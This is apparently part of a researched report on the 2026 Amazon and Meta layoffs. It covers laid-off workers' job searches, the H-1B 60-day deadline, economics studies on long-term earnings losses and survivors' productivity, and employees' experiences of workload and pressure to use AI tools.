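CNBC spoke to several former Amazon employees. Some had sent hundreds of applications without a reply, according to *Inteligența artificială schimbă radical piața muncii* (Mares, 2026), a Romanian summary of CNBC's report. Jake Linsley, who had spent almost six years at Amazon, took three months to find a job at a smaller medical technology company. The job paid less, but he expected it to be more stable.

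Others did well. An AWS engineer who lost his job in January told CNBC it was a blessing in disguise, because he had disliked the return-to-office rules and the pressure to use AI. Mares describes a former AWS engineer, possibly the same man, who took lower pay at an AI company for better hours and more advanced technology. Charles Broomfield, 25, also lost his AWS job in the January round and accepted an offer from Google in April. In Business Insider's *Engineering Analyst Got a Google Job Within 90 Days of AWS Layoff* (2026), he partly credits former college classmates who were willing to help. Another person laid off in the January round wrote on Reddit that they found a fully remote job so quickly that their whole severance payment went into savings.

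Free Press Journal's *Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), an article about former employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Intel, describes a worker who sent more than 8,000 applications. Some laid-off tech workers took lower-paid temporary jobs or left the industry, according to Nickelsburg's NPR report *In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers* (2026). Close said people whose severance ran out were selling stock they had intended for retirement or taking out second mortgages.

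These stories show the range of outcomes but not how common each was. Reporters look for striking cases, so someone who found a similar job at similar pay after four months is unlikely to make the news. Neither company has reported what happened to its former staff.

### Sixty days for visa holders

Laid-off employees on H-1B visas can't wait long for the job market to improve. US immigration rules generally give them up to 60 days after their employment ends, or until their authorized stay expires if that is sooner, to have a new employer file a petition for them. Otherwise they have to leave the country or apply for another status, such as dependent of a spouse, which may not allow them to work.

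The 60-day period normally starts after the last day for which the employer pays wages, so the notice period matters more to these workers than the severance. Amazon's 90 days of notice gave them about 150 days in total to find a new job. At Meta, an employee who left on July 22, the earliest date in the lawsuit over its May layoffs, had about 123 days. Both periods are shorter than the average job search, which takes six months. Severance helps with living expenses but does not extend the deadline. Meta also offered help with immigration questions.

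The deadline also weakens the worker's bargaining position. Someone who has to find a sponsor by a fixed date may take a worse job than a citizen with the same skills would accept.

### What earlier layoffs did to earnings

Over decades of research, economists have consistently found that displaced workers' income losses continue after they find new jobs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the 1980s after at least six years with their employers were still earning about 25% less than expected several years later.

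Laid-off workers lose much more when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter estimated how much men with at least three years in their jobs lost over the two decades after a mass layoff. In present value, the loss averaged 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Unemployment was well below 6% when Amazon made its cuts, so the smaller figure is the relevant one. If it applied to the employee with five years of service, severance would cover about a seventh of the loss at Amazon and a little over a third at Meta, before counting lost stock.

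The Pennsylvania finding may not apply to people laid off by Amazon and Meta. Many of the Pennsylvania workers came from declining heavy industry, where there were few similar jobs to move to. Engineers can more easily use their skills elsewhere, and plenty of people at Amazon and Meta had too little tenure to qualify for either study. But high pay doesn't protect people from large losses, and it can make those losses worse because few other employers pay as much as Meta.

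*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) covers people who lost their jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession. About 70% moved to employers that generally paid at least as well, yet their own wages still fell substantially. More than half of the wage loss came from the end of a good match between a particular worker and employer. An Amazon manager who spent ten years learning how to get decisions made there has lost more of this kind of match than a 25-year-old who had been at AWS for half a year. Lasting wage losses are therefore likely to be greatest among long-serving managers and specialists in internal systems.

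### Work after the cuts

Employees who remained at Amazon told CNBC that their workloads had grown and their work-life balance had worsened. Twelve current and former employees told Business Insider about anxiety and stricter performance reviews, according to Shopifreaks' *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (2026). Their views on AI were mixed. Andrew Z. Chen, a software engineer, could no longer imagine a workday without it, while a former product manager in Los Angeles thought people had adopted it mostly out of fear of becoming irrelevant.

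Bansal interviewed more than half a dozen current and former employees for The Guardian, and they were more critical. They complained about time lost to fixing AI's mistakes and worried that they were training their replacements. Fu spoke to an engineer with more than ten years at Amazon who had the same worry after losing his job. His managers had told him to document his use of AI constantly and estimate what it saved. Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told The Guardian that the "vast majority" of teams were getting a lot of value from the tools.

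The pressure to use AI produced some pointless work that did not help overworked teams. In Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), employees say colleagues used an internal program, MeshClaw, to automate unnecessary tasks so that their managers would see them using more AI.

More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter in late 2025 warning that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet, according to Fortune. The letter also covered clean energy and surveillance. People Matters reports that the signatories wanted an employee-led body to have authority over how Amazon deployed AI and whether it made AI-linked layoffs. One senior engineer said managers expected teams to do "twice as much work" because of tools that could not make up the difference. About 0.3% of Amazon's corporate employees signed the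 letter, compared with about 1% of Meta's staff who signed the petition there.

The two sets of interviews involved around 20 current and former employees of a company with more than 300,000 office workers, so they can't show how widespread these problems are.

Amazon kept making smaller cuts after January, including one in its Selling Partner Services team in May, which helps explain why employees feared more. One Reddit user who had lost a job in April suspected that the company was now laying people off in small batches. Small batches spare most employees each time, but nobody knows when the layoffs have ended. The former employee in Ireland said that at a brunch with friends in tech a month after the layoff, only the person who had already lost a job was calm.

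### Whether survivors work less or leave

In *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (2020), Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues tested how layoffs affect the workers who remain. They set up a call center, hired people for two shifts and laid off some of them before the second. The remaining workers' productivity fell by 12% compared with control groups, apparently because they thought the employer had treated their colleagues unfairly.

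The experiment deliberately excluded career concerns, since everyone knew the job would end after the second shift. Those concerns are strong at Amazon and Meta. An engineer who resents the layoffs may still work longer hours to avoid being laid off next, so output could rise for a while even as morale falls.

Companies that lay off workers also tend to have higher rates of resignation afterward, as Trevor and Nyberg (2008) found in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*. A poor job market and stock awards that employees forfeit if they quit should weaken this effect at Amazon and Meta. The employees best able to leave anyway are those with the most sought-after skills, who in 2026 were often AI specialists, whom both companies were trying to hire.

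Amazon doesn't publish how many employees resign. Meta's headcount fell between September 2025 and June 30, 2026 by about the number of jobs it had cut, so there is no sign of an exodus in that period. But June 30 was only six weeks after the May layoffs, and employees who decided to leave that summer would have needed time to find another job.
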